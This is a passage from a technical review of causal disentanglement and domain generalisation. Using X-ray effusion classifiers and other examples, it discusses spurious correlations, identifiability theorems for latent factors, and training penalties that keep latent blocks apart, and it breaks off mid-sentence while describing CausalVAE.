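The probability of effusion given a sign in the image depends on prevalence. Suppose 90% of patients with effusion show the sign, and so do 10% of the rest. If half of all patients have effusion, a patient with the sign has a 90% probability of effusion. If only 5% have it, that probability falls to 32%. A classifier that relies on the sign is still wrong 10% of the time, but predicting no effusion for everyone would now be wrong only 5% of the time. The premise that only the correlation shifts rules out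 a change in prevalence, though a real move between hospitals could easily change both.

Effects of the label can predict it better than its causes can. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) construct an example in which ten causes and a hidden influence determine a yes-or-no label. They compare three classifiers in two training environments and one new environment.

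| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes | 20% errors | 20% errors | 20% errors |
| The causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| One effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The unstable feature reflects the hidden influence almost perfectly in training but is random in the new environment. The feature caused by the label is reliable in every environment because the same mechanism always produces it, copying the label 90% of the time and the unstable feature otherwise. For prediction, then, a stable link to the label matters more than the direction of causation.

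Kostin and colleagues add the size of the shift. In their example, a label y has two causes and two symptoms. It equals the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom equals y plus noise of its own. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its old relation to the label. The mean squared errors of regressions fitted to the original data are:

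| Regression uses | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Both causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The last regression gives the shifted symptom a weight of 1/3, so a shift of t moves its predictions by t/3. Each of the two invariant regressions has a constant error at any t, as the argument implies, but the last regression has the lowest error of the three until t exceeds about 1.2, and it beats the regression on causes alone until t reaches about 2.4.

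### A shift in the mechanism itself

Suppose the amount of fluid is evenly spread across patients between 0 and 400 millilitres. Annotators at one hospital call anything above 100 millilitres an effusion, while those at another use a limit of 200. A classifier that uses only the fluid block and makes no errors at the first hospital misclassifies the quarter of patients at the second whose fluid falls between the two limits. The correlation with sex doesn't affect this error rate. Disentanglement still makes the error easier to fix, because the encoder measures fluid correctly and the classifier only needs a new threshold.

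A mechanism can also appear to shift because one of its inputs is missing. In Kostin and colleagues' example, a regression that uses only the first cause treats the second as noise. If the second cause then shifts by t, the error rises from 2 to 2 + t², although the equation for the label has not changed. A fixed mechanism guarantees a stable prediction only when the classifier has all the direct causes, or when the missing ones keep the same distribution and the same relation to the others.

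### Who decides which factors are non-causal?

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* uses a thought experiment to show that training images and labels alone cannot identify the spurious factor. In it, every waterbird is photographed on water and labeled 0, and every landbird is photographed on land and labeled 1. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds, but the bird is spurious if the task is to classify backgrounds. The images and labels are identical in both tasks, so an algorithm needs other information to tell which factor to ignore.

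Data from several environments help only if the environments differ in the right ways. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, Kostin and colleagues consider two training environments that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction then returns that cause alone, which gives the regression with error 2 + t². On gene-expression measurements, which probably have many unobserved common causes, the method accepted no set of features. Kostin and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell from training data, however much there is, whether a link will hold in an unobserved environment.

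Labelled examples from the new environment can reveal a shift. If two candidate predictors differ in mean squared error by Δ, choosing between them takes on the order of 1/Δ examples, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably choose correctly with far fewer. Large shifts create large differences in error, so they take fewer examples to detect. The 1/Δ rule applies once there are enough examples to estimate how the features vary, and that minimum grows with the number of features.

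Without such examples, somebody has to supply the answer from knowledge of the task. The superclass paper uses the category that all the labels belong to, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. A person enters the category as a text prompt for CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions. The image regions that CLIP associates with the prompt then guide how the latents are divided into a relevant and an irrelevant block. Replacing "dog" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points across six versions of a task on dog breeds.

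### The cost of deciding wrongly

The same paper proves a theorem about when to drop a feature. The theorem covers a case with two features, one of which determines the label through a linear equation with noise. The features are strongly correlated in training and uncorrelated when the model is used. The theorem compares ordinary least squares on each feature alone and on both together.

If we know which feature determines the label, the best choice is to use it alone, as in the earlier comparison. If we don't know, the theorem asks which choice has the smallest error in the worst case. With n training examples, label noise of variance σ² and a training correlation of ρ, the expected extra error is again σ²/n for the right feature alone and 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)) for both. For the wrong feature alone it is

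r(1 + ρ²) + σ²/n

where r is the variance of the label apart from noise.

The next table gives the three errors for n = 100, σ² = 1, r = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the correlation between sex and effusion in the X-ray training set.

| Regression uses | First feature determines the label | Second feature determines the label | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Second feature only | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
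| Both features | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Dropping the wrong feature is worse than always predicting the average label, which would have an error of 1. More data does not reduce this error, because the term r(1 + ρ²) doesn't depend on n, while the error of using both features shrinks towards zero as n grows. With these values, six examples are enough for the theorem to hold.

In causal disentanglement, reserving a block for the label therefore relies on having identified the right factor. This is a safe assumption for sex and effusion, because the researchers created the correlation themselves. The theorem may still overstate how well the restricted regression works, since it assumes that the features are free of noise and that the right one contains everything predictable about the label. Under those assumptions, a second feature wouldn't improve the prediction even while the correlation lasts.

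### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Real data seldom meet those assumptions. The strongest evidence against restricting a classifier to causal factors comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, a large comparison across 16 classification tasks on tables of survey, school and hospital data. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some groups of people or institutions, then tested them on those same groups and on a held-out group. The study used no encoder, but each column of a table already describes one property, such as age or education, so the factors are about as separate as an encoder could make them.

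Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to defend. A wider selection, "arguably causal", adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may affect in turn. In the diabetes task, for instance, education is causal, while obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. Five of the tasks look like this:

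| Outcome to predict | Held-out group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

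The main comparison covered 42,000 trained models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to withstand shifts. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, on both the training groups and the held-out group. The models with the arguably causal features likewise did better than those with the causal features in all 16.

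Disentanglement is supposed to keep error constant across groups, so lower accuracy alone would not refute the argument for it. But the causal models' error was no more constant than that of the models using all features. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training groups to the held-out group with all features than with the causal ones. The drop was smaller with the causal features only for death in hospital, because the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on the held-out group in all five tasks that had such features.

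Algorithms did not choose causes better than people did. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified any causes in only one. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and they left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the outcome.

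Part of the result reflects how few features the strict selections contain. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. But this doesn't explain the comparison with the arguably causal features, which are far more numerous. In 15 tasks, models using them had a drop in accuracy indistinguishable from that of models using all features, so even the broader selection brought no visible gain in stability.

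Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, which guarantees that a predictor based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error if the features can change by any amount between environments while the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed. They doubt that these conditions are common in data about people. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. In their simulations, as in the example of the two symptoms, causal features predicted better only after a strong shift.

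### The reply

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley et al., 2025) argues that the features Nastl and Hardt tested did not satisfy the theory's assumptions. It examines the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health coverage and voting. In Nastl and Hardt's published measurements, many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups were labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relation changed little or not at all, so the full model had reliable information that the causal model lacked.

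Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured common causes distorted the relations. A third possibility is that other causes of the outcome shifted. Under the theory, the outcome has a stable relation to all its direct causes together, but its relation to a single cause can change when another cause shifts, as in the regression with error 2 + t². Place of birth could be a genuine cause of income and still predict it differently in New England.

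They also ran a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data as well, a regression on all features was better. With s = −1, the regression on x alone was. If all the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1 and B is the sum of the squared entries of b, the regression on x has an error of 1 + B in both cases. The error of the full regression rises from 1 to 1 + 4B. The result follows directly from the design. Since r appears in the equation for y, changing s also alters the mechanism that produces the label, so the simulation illustrates the harm of unstable features in general more than the harm of non-causal ones.

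The reply is a convincing explanation of why the full models won, but practitioners can't use it to pick better features in advance. To measure how much a relation changes, they need labelled data from the new group, and with such data they can compare the predictors directly. The researchers in the X-ray experiments don't have this problem because they know where the correlation came from and can reverse it. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually doesn't know the source of the correlation and can't reverse it.

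## When can causal factors be recovered from data?

The argument for causal disentanglement assumes an encoder that recovers each causal factor separately. Unlabelled images alone can't guarantee such an encoder, however many there are, because an encoder that mixes the factors can explain the images equally well. Extra information, such as interventions, pairs of related images or labels for many tasks, can rule out the encoder that mixes them. Researchers call the factors identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

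### Why images alone are not enough

Let s₁ be the amount of fluid in an X-ray and s₂ a continuous measure of the anatomy that differs between the sexes, since many of the theorems need continuous factors. Suppose the two are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the image is x = g(s₁, s₂). Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

z₂ = (s₁ − s₂) / √2

These latents are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second model can draw z₁ and z₂ from this distribution, compute s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and then apply g. Both models produce exactly the same distribution of images, but one model's encoder separates fluid from anatomy and the other's mixes them. An independent prior favours mixing when the factors are correlated, but here they are independent, so the prior does not favour either encoder.

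Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem affects any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not only Gaussian ones. Their proof converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching Gaussian value, rotates the Gaussian values, and reverses the first two steps. The result has the same distribution as the original factors, but every new latent depends on every factor. For example, a patient at the 90th percentile for fluid and the 50th for anatomy gets two latents at the 82nd percentile. If only the anatomy changes, to the 90th percentile, the latents move to the 97th and the 50th. Infinitely many rotations have this effect, so infinitely many encoders mix the factors in this way.

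The same problem arises when the true factors are dependent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Darmois construction, which replaces each observed variable with its percentile among cases that share the values of the earlier variables. For example, a person's height could be replaced with their height percentile among people with the same foot length. The resulting latents are always independent, whatever the true factors were. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) had already shown that there are always infinitely many sets of independent latents if nothing restricts how the factors combine to form the observation.

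Linear mixing is an exception. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian factors make linear models identifiable. The exact condition, given by Gresele and colleagues, is that at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, where the range of one latent depends on the value of the other, so the rotated latents are not independent. The exception covers only linear mixing because a nonlinear encoder can bend the diamond back into a square, which makes the latents independent while they still mix the original factors.

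*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help, because the two models would fit even an infinite number of images equally well. But the theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that a method could exploit if its assumptions match that structure. When they trained more than 12,000 models, the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

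Some researchers look for this structure in how factors form the image. Gresele and colleagues assume that different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions, a condition that Simon and colleagues later used in their proof. This assumption rules out the Darmois construction and the rotated Gaussian in many cases. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) rules out the rotated Gaussian by assuming instead that each factor affects only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern.

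### Several environments or a time series

Gresele and colleagues also describe the more common remedy of recording one more variable, such as the hospital, the time or a class label. The factors must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians in two hospitals. Both have variance 1 in the first hospital, but the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second. The rotated latents z₁ and z₂ are independent in the first hospital but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. An encoder that must produce independent latents in both hospitals therefore can't use this rotation, or any other that mixes the factors. If both variances had risen to 4, every rotation would still give independent latents. The earlier example of foot length and height had this problem, because the two measurements had equal variance within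 every group.

The changes between environments must also affect enough of the factors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a counterexample in which two Gaussian factors with equal variance keep the same distribution in every environment. A model can rotate these two without altering any of the data, even if it separates all the other factors correctly.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many identifiability proofs of this kind rely on the same quantity:

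log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀)

This is the change in the log density of the latents between a reference environment a₀ and another environment a. Suppose two models fit the images in every environment, and a function t converts the latents of one into those of the other. Converting the latents rescales their density, but by the same amount in every environment, so the rescaling cancels from the difference. For each image, the change in the log density of its latents is therefore the same under both models.

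How much this determines depends on how the latents' distribution changes between environments. If the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, the difference in log density between environments is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. If the means also shift in enough different directions, the two models' latents must be linear functions of each other, up to constants. Mean shifts can thus rule out nonlinear mixing but leave the latents linearly entangled. Changes in the ratio of variances can rule out linear mixing too. Yi and colleagues also warn that models can agree in all the observed environments and disagree in a new one, unless the same equations hold there.

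Structure in time can take the place of separate environments. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent signals with variance 1, and the correlation between successive values is 0.9 for s₁ and 0.1 for s₂. The rotated latents are uncorrelated at any one moment, but z₁ now and z₂ one step later have a covariance of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Requiring the latents to be independent of each other across time steps therefore rules out the rotation. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the nonlinear problem "seriously unidentifiable" without structure of this sort. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes a 2016 method with Hiroshi Morioka as their first for nonlinear mixing that provably recovers the independent components, based on their structure in time.

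Like the confounder labels that Liu and colleagues use, the recorded variable helps against a spurious correlation only if it fully accounts for that correlation. In the common-cause version of the X-ray example, the variable would have to show whether each image came from the lung ward or the screening clinic.

### Interventions on single factors

An intervention changes one factor's mechanism and leaves the others alone, so a comparison of data sets can reveal which part of the image depends on that factor. Suppose two data sets both come from hard interventions on fluid, which set its amount without regard to anatomy. Fluid is Gaussian with variance 1 in both, but its mean is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Anatomy has the same distribution in both. For any image x,

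log [p₂(x) / p₁(x)] = s₁ − ½

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of images in the two data sets. The distribution of anatomy and the process that forms the image are the same in both, so they cancel. Nobody needs to know the factors to estimate the left-hand side. If the data sets are equally large, a classifier trained to tell which one an image came from learns this log ratio, and its output is then a measurement of fluid.

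This calculation needs two hard interventions on the same factor, because each one removes the correlation between fluid and anatomy. If the first data set had instead been an ordinary collection in which the two were correlated, the ratio would have depended on both.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, review the theorems based on interventions. By their account, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) and Varıcı and colleagues (2025) proved the main results for images that depend on the factors in a general nonlinear way. These recover every factor, up to order and a smooth distortion of each, under the following conditions:

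- Each intervention changes exactly one factor and cuts its dependence on its causes.
- Every factor has a pair of interventions, and the log ratio between the two changes with the factor's value almost everywhere.
- The samples in each data set are independent, and the number of factors is known.

Other results rely on weaker assumptions about the interventions but stronger ones about the model. Squires and colleagues (2023) worked with linear models. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) assumed that the observation is a polynomial function of the factors, and used the fact that setting a factor without regard to the others can create independent support. Their method recovers blocks of factors up to a linear map and an added constant.

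These theorems allow the factors to influence one another, so they suit correlated data better than methods that require independence, but the data they require are harder to obtain. Nobody can set a patient's sex or amount of fluid, and a difference in fluid between two hospitals counts as an intervention on fluid only if their patients differ in no other way.

### Paired views that share some factors

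Suppose each patient has two X-rays, one taken before doctors drained fluid and one taken after. An encoder that must give the same output for both images can't encode the amount of fluid. If it must also keep as much information as possible, it has to keep everything the two images share, including anatomy.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021, summarised by Acartürk and colleagues, that identifies the factors shared by paired observations as a block. The two observations in each pair share these "content" factors, while the remaining "style" factors vary enough between them. The theorem holds even if content and style depend on each other causally. An output that is always the same for both observations can't depend on any factor that varies between them, so it depends only on content. If the output also preserves all the shared information, it must be an invertible function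 of the content. This argument doesn't separate the content factors from one another.

The pairs have to match the task. X-rays from before and after drainage isolate anatomy, but a classifier for effusion needs a block that contains fluid and not sex. Learning that block would take pairs with the same amount of fluid and different anatomy, so the two images would have to come from different patients. Researchers could match men and women by the amount of fluid, but they would need measurements of it. Any factor that never differs within a pair, such as the scanner, also ends up in the content block.

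### Many tasks that each need few factors

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that labels for many different tasks can also identify the factors. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that each label depends on a weighted sum of the true factors, that most of the weights are zero, and that the weights differ from task to task. One shared encoder is trained to fit every task perfectly with no more nonzero weights than the true factors would need. With infinitely many tasks, any encoder that meets these conditions recovers every factor, up to order and scale.

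The proof first reduces the problem to linear mixing. Let f(x) be the true factors, f̂(x) the learned latents, and w and ŵ the true and learned weights for a task. A perfect fit means w f(x) = ŵ f̂(x) for every image. If the tasks include as many linearly independent weight vectors as there are factors, then f(x) = L f̂(x) for some invertible matrix L, and the learned weights are ŵ = wL.

The second step is to count nonzero weights. A learned latent needs a nonzero weight in every task that uses any factor to which the latent contributes. Because L is invertible, each factor can be matched with a different latent that contributes to it, so the learned weights can't be sparser than the true ones. If the latent matched with fluid also contributes to anatomy, any task that uses anatomy but not fluid needs an extra nonzero weight, and the encoder exceeds the number it is allowed.

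This argument works only if, for every factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. Each task can use more than one factor. If the factors are fluid, anatomy and posture, it is enough to have some tasks that use fluid and anatomy, some that use anatomy and posture, and some that use fluid and posture.

The weights must also vary enough to prevent exact cancellation. If every task that used both fluid and anatomy gave them equal weights, a mixed latent s₁ + s₂ would need one weight where the true factors need two, so mixing could make the weights sparser. Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out by requiring such coincidences to have probability zero.

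Theorem 3.1 doesn't require independent factors. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on the Shapes3D images by correlating the factors and generating labels from sparse random weights. With a lasso penalty on the task weights, their method recovered the factors well at some penalty strengths, even when the correlations were strong. A competing method, which used a ridge penalty and then searched for independent latents, got much worse as the correlations increased. But the labels were designed to fit the theory, and the researchers left open how to choose the penalty strength. Performance on held-out data can't determine the right strength, because latents that mix the factors can fit equally well.

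A similar argument applies to physical systems, with causal arrows in place of weights. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies parameters such as mass and friction, which stay fixed during one trajectory but differ between trajectories. An encoder turns the trajectory into latent parameters, and a decoder uses them to predict each next state. If one parameter affects only the first component of the state and another affects only the second, the true model has two arrows. A model that replaces the parameters with half their sum and half their difference has four, because each component then depends on both latents.

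Under their theorem, a model with no more arrows than the true system recovers the parameters, up to order and smooth distortion, if two conditions hold. First, no parameter may influence everything that another one influences. Second, the system's response to the parameters must vary enough for their effects to be distinguishable. Another version of the theorem has a weaker requirement because it lets the arrows depend on the current state. For instance, the mass of a ball may affect another ball only while they collide. A parameter then violates the first condition only if some other parameter influences all the same components at all times.

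Baumgartner and colleagues simulated four systems, with eight training runs for each. A decoder with one fixed set of arrows separated the parameters almost perfectly in the two systems that pass the first test, but not in the other two. A decoder with state-dependent arrows and a sparsity penalty did well in all four. An ordinary transformer also did well on colliding balls, so the penalty isn't always necessary. The theorem doesn't assume independent parameters, but the training method uses an independent Gaussian prior, which could push the latents towards mixing if the parameters were correlated.

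### Recovering only the label's block

Separating the label's block of latents from the rest is enough to stop a leak. If the effusion block contains two latents that both mix the fluid's volume with its position, the block may still contain nothing about the patient's sex. Acartürk and colleagues prove a theorem for this easier goal. The theorem allows interventions that have unknown targets, change several factors at once, and leave those factors partly dependent on their causes.

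The theorem concerns the active block, the set of factors whose mechanisms change in at least one environment. It assumes that every direct cause of an active factor is also active, that the environments differ in enough ways to cover the whole block, and that the image determines the factors exactly. If the encoder preserves all the information in the image and confines the differences between environments to as many latents as there are active factors, those latents are an invertible function of the active block alone.

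To see why, suppose that in the example with fluid and anatomy, the mean of fluid rises from 0 to 1 between two environments while the distribution of anatomy at each level of fluid stays the same. The log ratio of the densities is again s₁ − ½. The next table shows it in terms of the latents of three encoders.

| Latents (z₁, z₂) | Log ratio | Confined to z₁? |
|---|---|---|
| (s₁, s₂) | z₁ − ½ | Yes |
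| (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) | ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½ | No |
| (s₁, s₁ + s₂) | z₁ − ½ | Yes |

The requirement excludes the second encoder but accepts the third, whose second latent still contains fluid. This is harmless for a classifier that uses only z₁, since z₁ contains no anatomy. The requirement guarantees that other factors stay out of the active block, but not that the active factors stay out of the remaining latents. In the general proof, the directions in which the log ratios change span the active block, and an encoder can confine them all to the chosen latents only if those latents don't depend on any inactive factor.

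For the effusion classifier, the hospitals would have to differ in how much fluid their patients have, but not in the distribution of anatomy among patients with the same amount of fluid. A correlation shift doesn't meet this condition. If the correlation between s₁ and s₂ falls from 0.8 to 0, the log ratio depends on both factors, so both belong to the active block and the theorem doesn't separate them. Data in which the spurious correlation weakens can show that a classifier relies on it, but we can't use this theorem to isolate the right block from such data.

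The latents in a recovered block may also be a nonlinear mixture of the block's own factors. A classifier that predicts the label from these latents may then need to be nonlinear, even if the label depends on the factors in a simple way.

### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Acartürk and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated six-joint robot arm recorded by two cameras. They trained the encoder without labels, then used 1,000 labelled examples to convert its latents into joint angles. In the first test, the data met the conditions for recovering each joint separately. The root-mean-square error ranged from 7 to 27 degrees across the joints, similar to that of a supervised method trained with labels for 5% of the data. With all the labels, the supervised method's errors fell to between 2 and 6 degrees.

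The second test broke several assumptions. The images were successive video frames, so they were not independent. Each environment mainly moved one joint, by at least 0.5 radians, but also moved the others by up to 0.05 radians. The encoder had more latents than the arm had joints. A penalty encouraged the encoder to confine the differences between environments to six chosen latents. The table shows how much of the variance in the joint angles a nonlinear model could explain from those six latents alone and from all the latents.

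| Number of latents | Penalty | Six chosen latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 33% | 72% |
| 16 | Yes | 58% | 63% |
| 32 | None | 23% | 77% |
| 32 | Yes | 61% | 67% |

The penalty moved most of the available information into the chosen latents but lost some of it altogether. This is encouraging for a method whose assumptions all failed to some degree, although each result comes from a single training run. All six joints were in the active block and nothing else in the scene varied, so the test measured whether the chosen latents contained the right information but not whether they excluded a correlated factor. It therefore provides little evidence about leakage.

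Noise in the image can prevent an encoder from recovering the causal factors even when training succeeds. Acartürk and colleagues assume that the image determines the factors exactly, and found that a joint hidden from the camera was hard to recover without a second view. Theorem 3.1 of Lachapelle and colleagues likewise assumes that each label depends on factors that an encoder can compute from the image. In the earlier Gaussian example, noise made the best estimate of s₁ depend on both observations. If many tasks depended on s₁ alone, the encoder with the sparsest weights would learn this estimate as one of its latents. These theorems therefore help more with the ambiguity of unlabelled data than with the leak that noise causes in supervised training.

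*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise that depends on the latent factors. In its example, the latent factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer, and the noise is how deeply the patient breathed in for the X-ray. The disease may affect breathing, and breathing changes many parts of the image. Earlier theorems divide the observation into three parts and assume that these are independent once the latent factors are known. Breathing violates this assumption because it links different parts of the image even among patients whose cancer is in the same state.

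Li and colleagues measure the size of the violation and derive two results. The original proof uses a set of numbers, called spectral values, to distinguish the states of the latents, and the violation can move each value by only a limited amount. Values of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, remain distinct if each can move by at most 0.1, but may coincide if each can move by 0.2. If the violation is too small to make any two values coincide, the latents can still be identified separately from the noise, up to an invertible function.

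For larger violations, the second theorem limits the error of the recovered latents to

(κδ + κ̂δ̂) / c

Here δ bounds the size of the violation, κ measures how much it can change the spectral values, and the symbols with hats are the same quantities for the learned model. The constant c measures how clearly different latents produce different observations. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to the violations, but it can be large when different states of the disease produce similar images. On synthetic data, their method recovered the latents better than five alternatives in both situations, and it performed worse when they removed the link between latents and noise from the model.

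Both results are hard to apply to a particular data set because κ and c depend on the true latents, which nobody observes. The exact result also needs gaps between the spectral values. A latent that varies continuously normally produces a continuous range of them, so this result fits a disease with a few distinct stages better than a continuous quantity such as the amount of fluid. To recover individual factors, Li and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent, or that a known variable such as the hospital explains their dependence. A correlation with an unrecorded cause violates that assumption too. Their error bound doesn't cover the recovery of individual factors.

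## How are encoders trained to keep the factors apart?

An encoder trained only on diagnosis and sex labels won't necessarily separate the two, because mixing them can lower its training error. Researchers encourage separation by penalising dependence between the latents, or by giving the network information that ordinary labels don't contain, such as a causal graph or pairs of images that share some factors.

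### Penalising dependence between blocks

One approach gives each label its own block of latents and its own linear classifier, as Müller and Berens do for effusion and sex. The encoder and the classifiers then minimise

L = (effusion loss) + (sex loss) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two blocks, D measures how dependent they are in the current batch of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There are several choices for D, and Müller and colleagues have compared such measures on medical images.

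Distance correlation needs no extra network. For each block, a square table holds the distances between all pairs of images in the batch. Each entry is adjusted by subtracting its row and column averages and adding the overall average. The distance correlation is the square root of the correlation between the two adjusted tables. Distance correlation detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses. If one latent is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their ordinary correlation is zero but their distance correlation is 0.56.

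Maximum mean discrepancy compares two collections of vectors. The first contains the real combinations of z₁ and z₂. The second combines z₁ from one patient with z₂ from another, which breaks any dependence between the blocks. With k(a, b) for a measure of similarity that falls with distance, the squared discrepancy is

(average k within the first) + (average k within the second) − 2 · (average k between them)

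For a suitable k and enough data, this is zero only if the two collections have the same distribution, which means the blocks are independent.

Mutual information usually has no formula for latents that come from a neural network, so a second network has to estimate it. The estimator MINE trains a network T to give real combinations higher scores than shuffled ones, using the inequality

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)]

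T learns to maximise the right-hand side while the encoder learns to minimise it. Funke and colleagues point out that minimising a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information itself falls. A later estimator, CLUB, uses an upper bound instead.

One comparison used a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones while the encoder learns to make it fail. This adversarial training is hard to tune. On small synthetic tasks, the best learning rate changed with the noise, the correlation and the number of factors.

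In adversarial removal, a classifier learns to predict the patient's sex from the effusion block, and the encoder learns to increase that classifier's error. This method doesn't need a second block, and this part of the training needs only the label for the non-causal factor.

If these methods fully succeed on correlated data, they remove too much. Suppose the effusion predictions for the X-ray training set are independent of sex. They then agree with the rule "men have effusion, women don't" for 50% of patients, while the true diagnoses agree with it for 95%. Every correct prediction either agrees with the rule or concerns one of the 5% of patients who are exceptions, so accuracy can't exceed 55%. A classifier that reaches this limit is correct for all the exceptions but for only around 53% of the other patients. In practice a small λ prevents such a large loss of accuracy, but it also leaves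 some of the dependence.

### Shuffling among examples with the same label

Conditional independence avoids this conflict, because it allows the blocks to be as correlated as the factors are. Funke and colleagues enforce it by restricting the shuffling to images that share a label:

1. Encode a batch of labelled images and split the latents into one block per factor.
2. Predict each factor from its own block and compute the classification loss.
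3. For each factor and each of its values, select the images in the batch with that value.
4. Keep each selected image's block for that factor, but replace its other blocks with those of another selected image.
5. Train a discriminator to increase, and the encoder to decrease, log D(real) + log(1 − D(shuffled)), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a combination is real.

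The encoder minimises this last quantity together with the classification loss. In the X-ray example, one round of shuffling swaps the sex blocks among patients with effusion. This makes no detectable difference unless the effusion block also reveals sex. In that case, some shuffled combinations are inconsistent, with a woman's effusion block next to a man's sex block.

The stronger the correlation, the rarer such contradictions are and the weaker the training signal is. Since 95% of the patients with effusion are men, only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the shuffled combinations contain a contradiction. Even if the effusion block revealed sex perfectly, the best possible discriminator would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, the discriminator could not detect the leak.

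The main test on photographs is the CelebA experiment described earlier, in which this method reduced the error rate on unsmiling men from 49% to 25%. The training set had 10,260 faces, and the encoder was a small network with ten latents in two blocks of five. The researchers also tested the same models on photographs with the natural correlation between being a man and smiling, where the method reduced the error rate on unsmiling men from 51% to 29%. The DCI disentanglement score on uncorrelated images was 0.46 with plain training, 0.60 with unconditional shuffling and 0.81 with this method.

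The method also works when some labels are missing, since each round of shuffling needs only the label that the selected images share. With as few as 513 labels per attribute, it still did better than the two alternatives under a correlation shift.

The synthetic classification results are weaker evidence for the training procedure because the researchers skipped the training and used the solution they already knew to be correct. They first checked that a discriminator could not beat chance on it. This check confirms that the correct encoder satisfies the constraint, but only the experiments on digits and faces test whether training finds such an encoder.

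Continuous factors such as the amount of fluid don't fit the procedure, because hardly any two images share an exact value. The procedure also needs more computation as the number of factors and values grows, whereas unconditional shuffling needs a constant amount. The method doesn't use variational autoencoders, because their independent prior would work against its goal.

### Putting a causal graph into the autoencoder

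Another way to resolve that conflict is to replace the independent prior. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses images of a swinging pendulum and a light. The pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow's length and position, so accurate latents for these four factors can't be independent.

Their encoder first produces independent noise variables ε, one per factor. A causal layer then turns these into latents:

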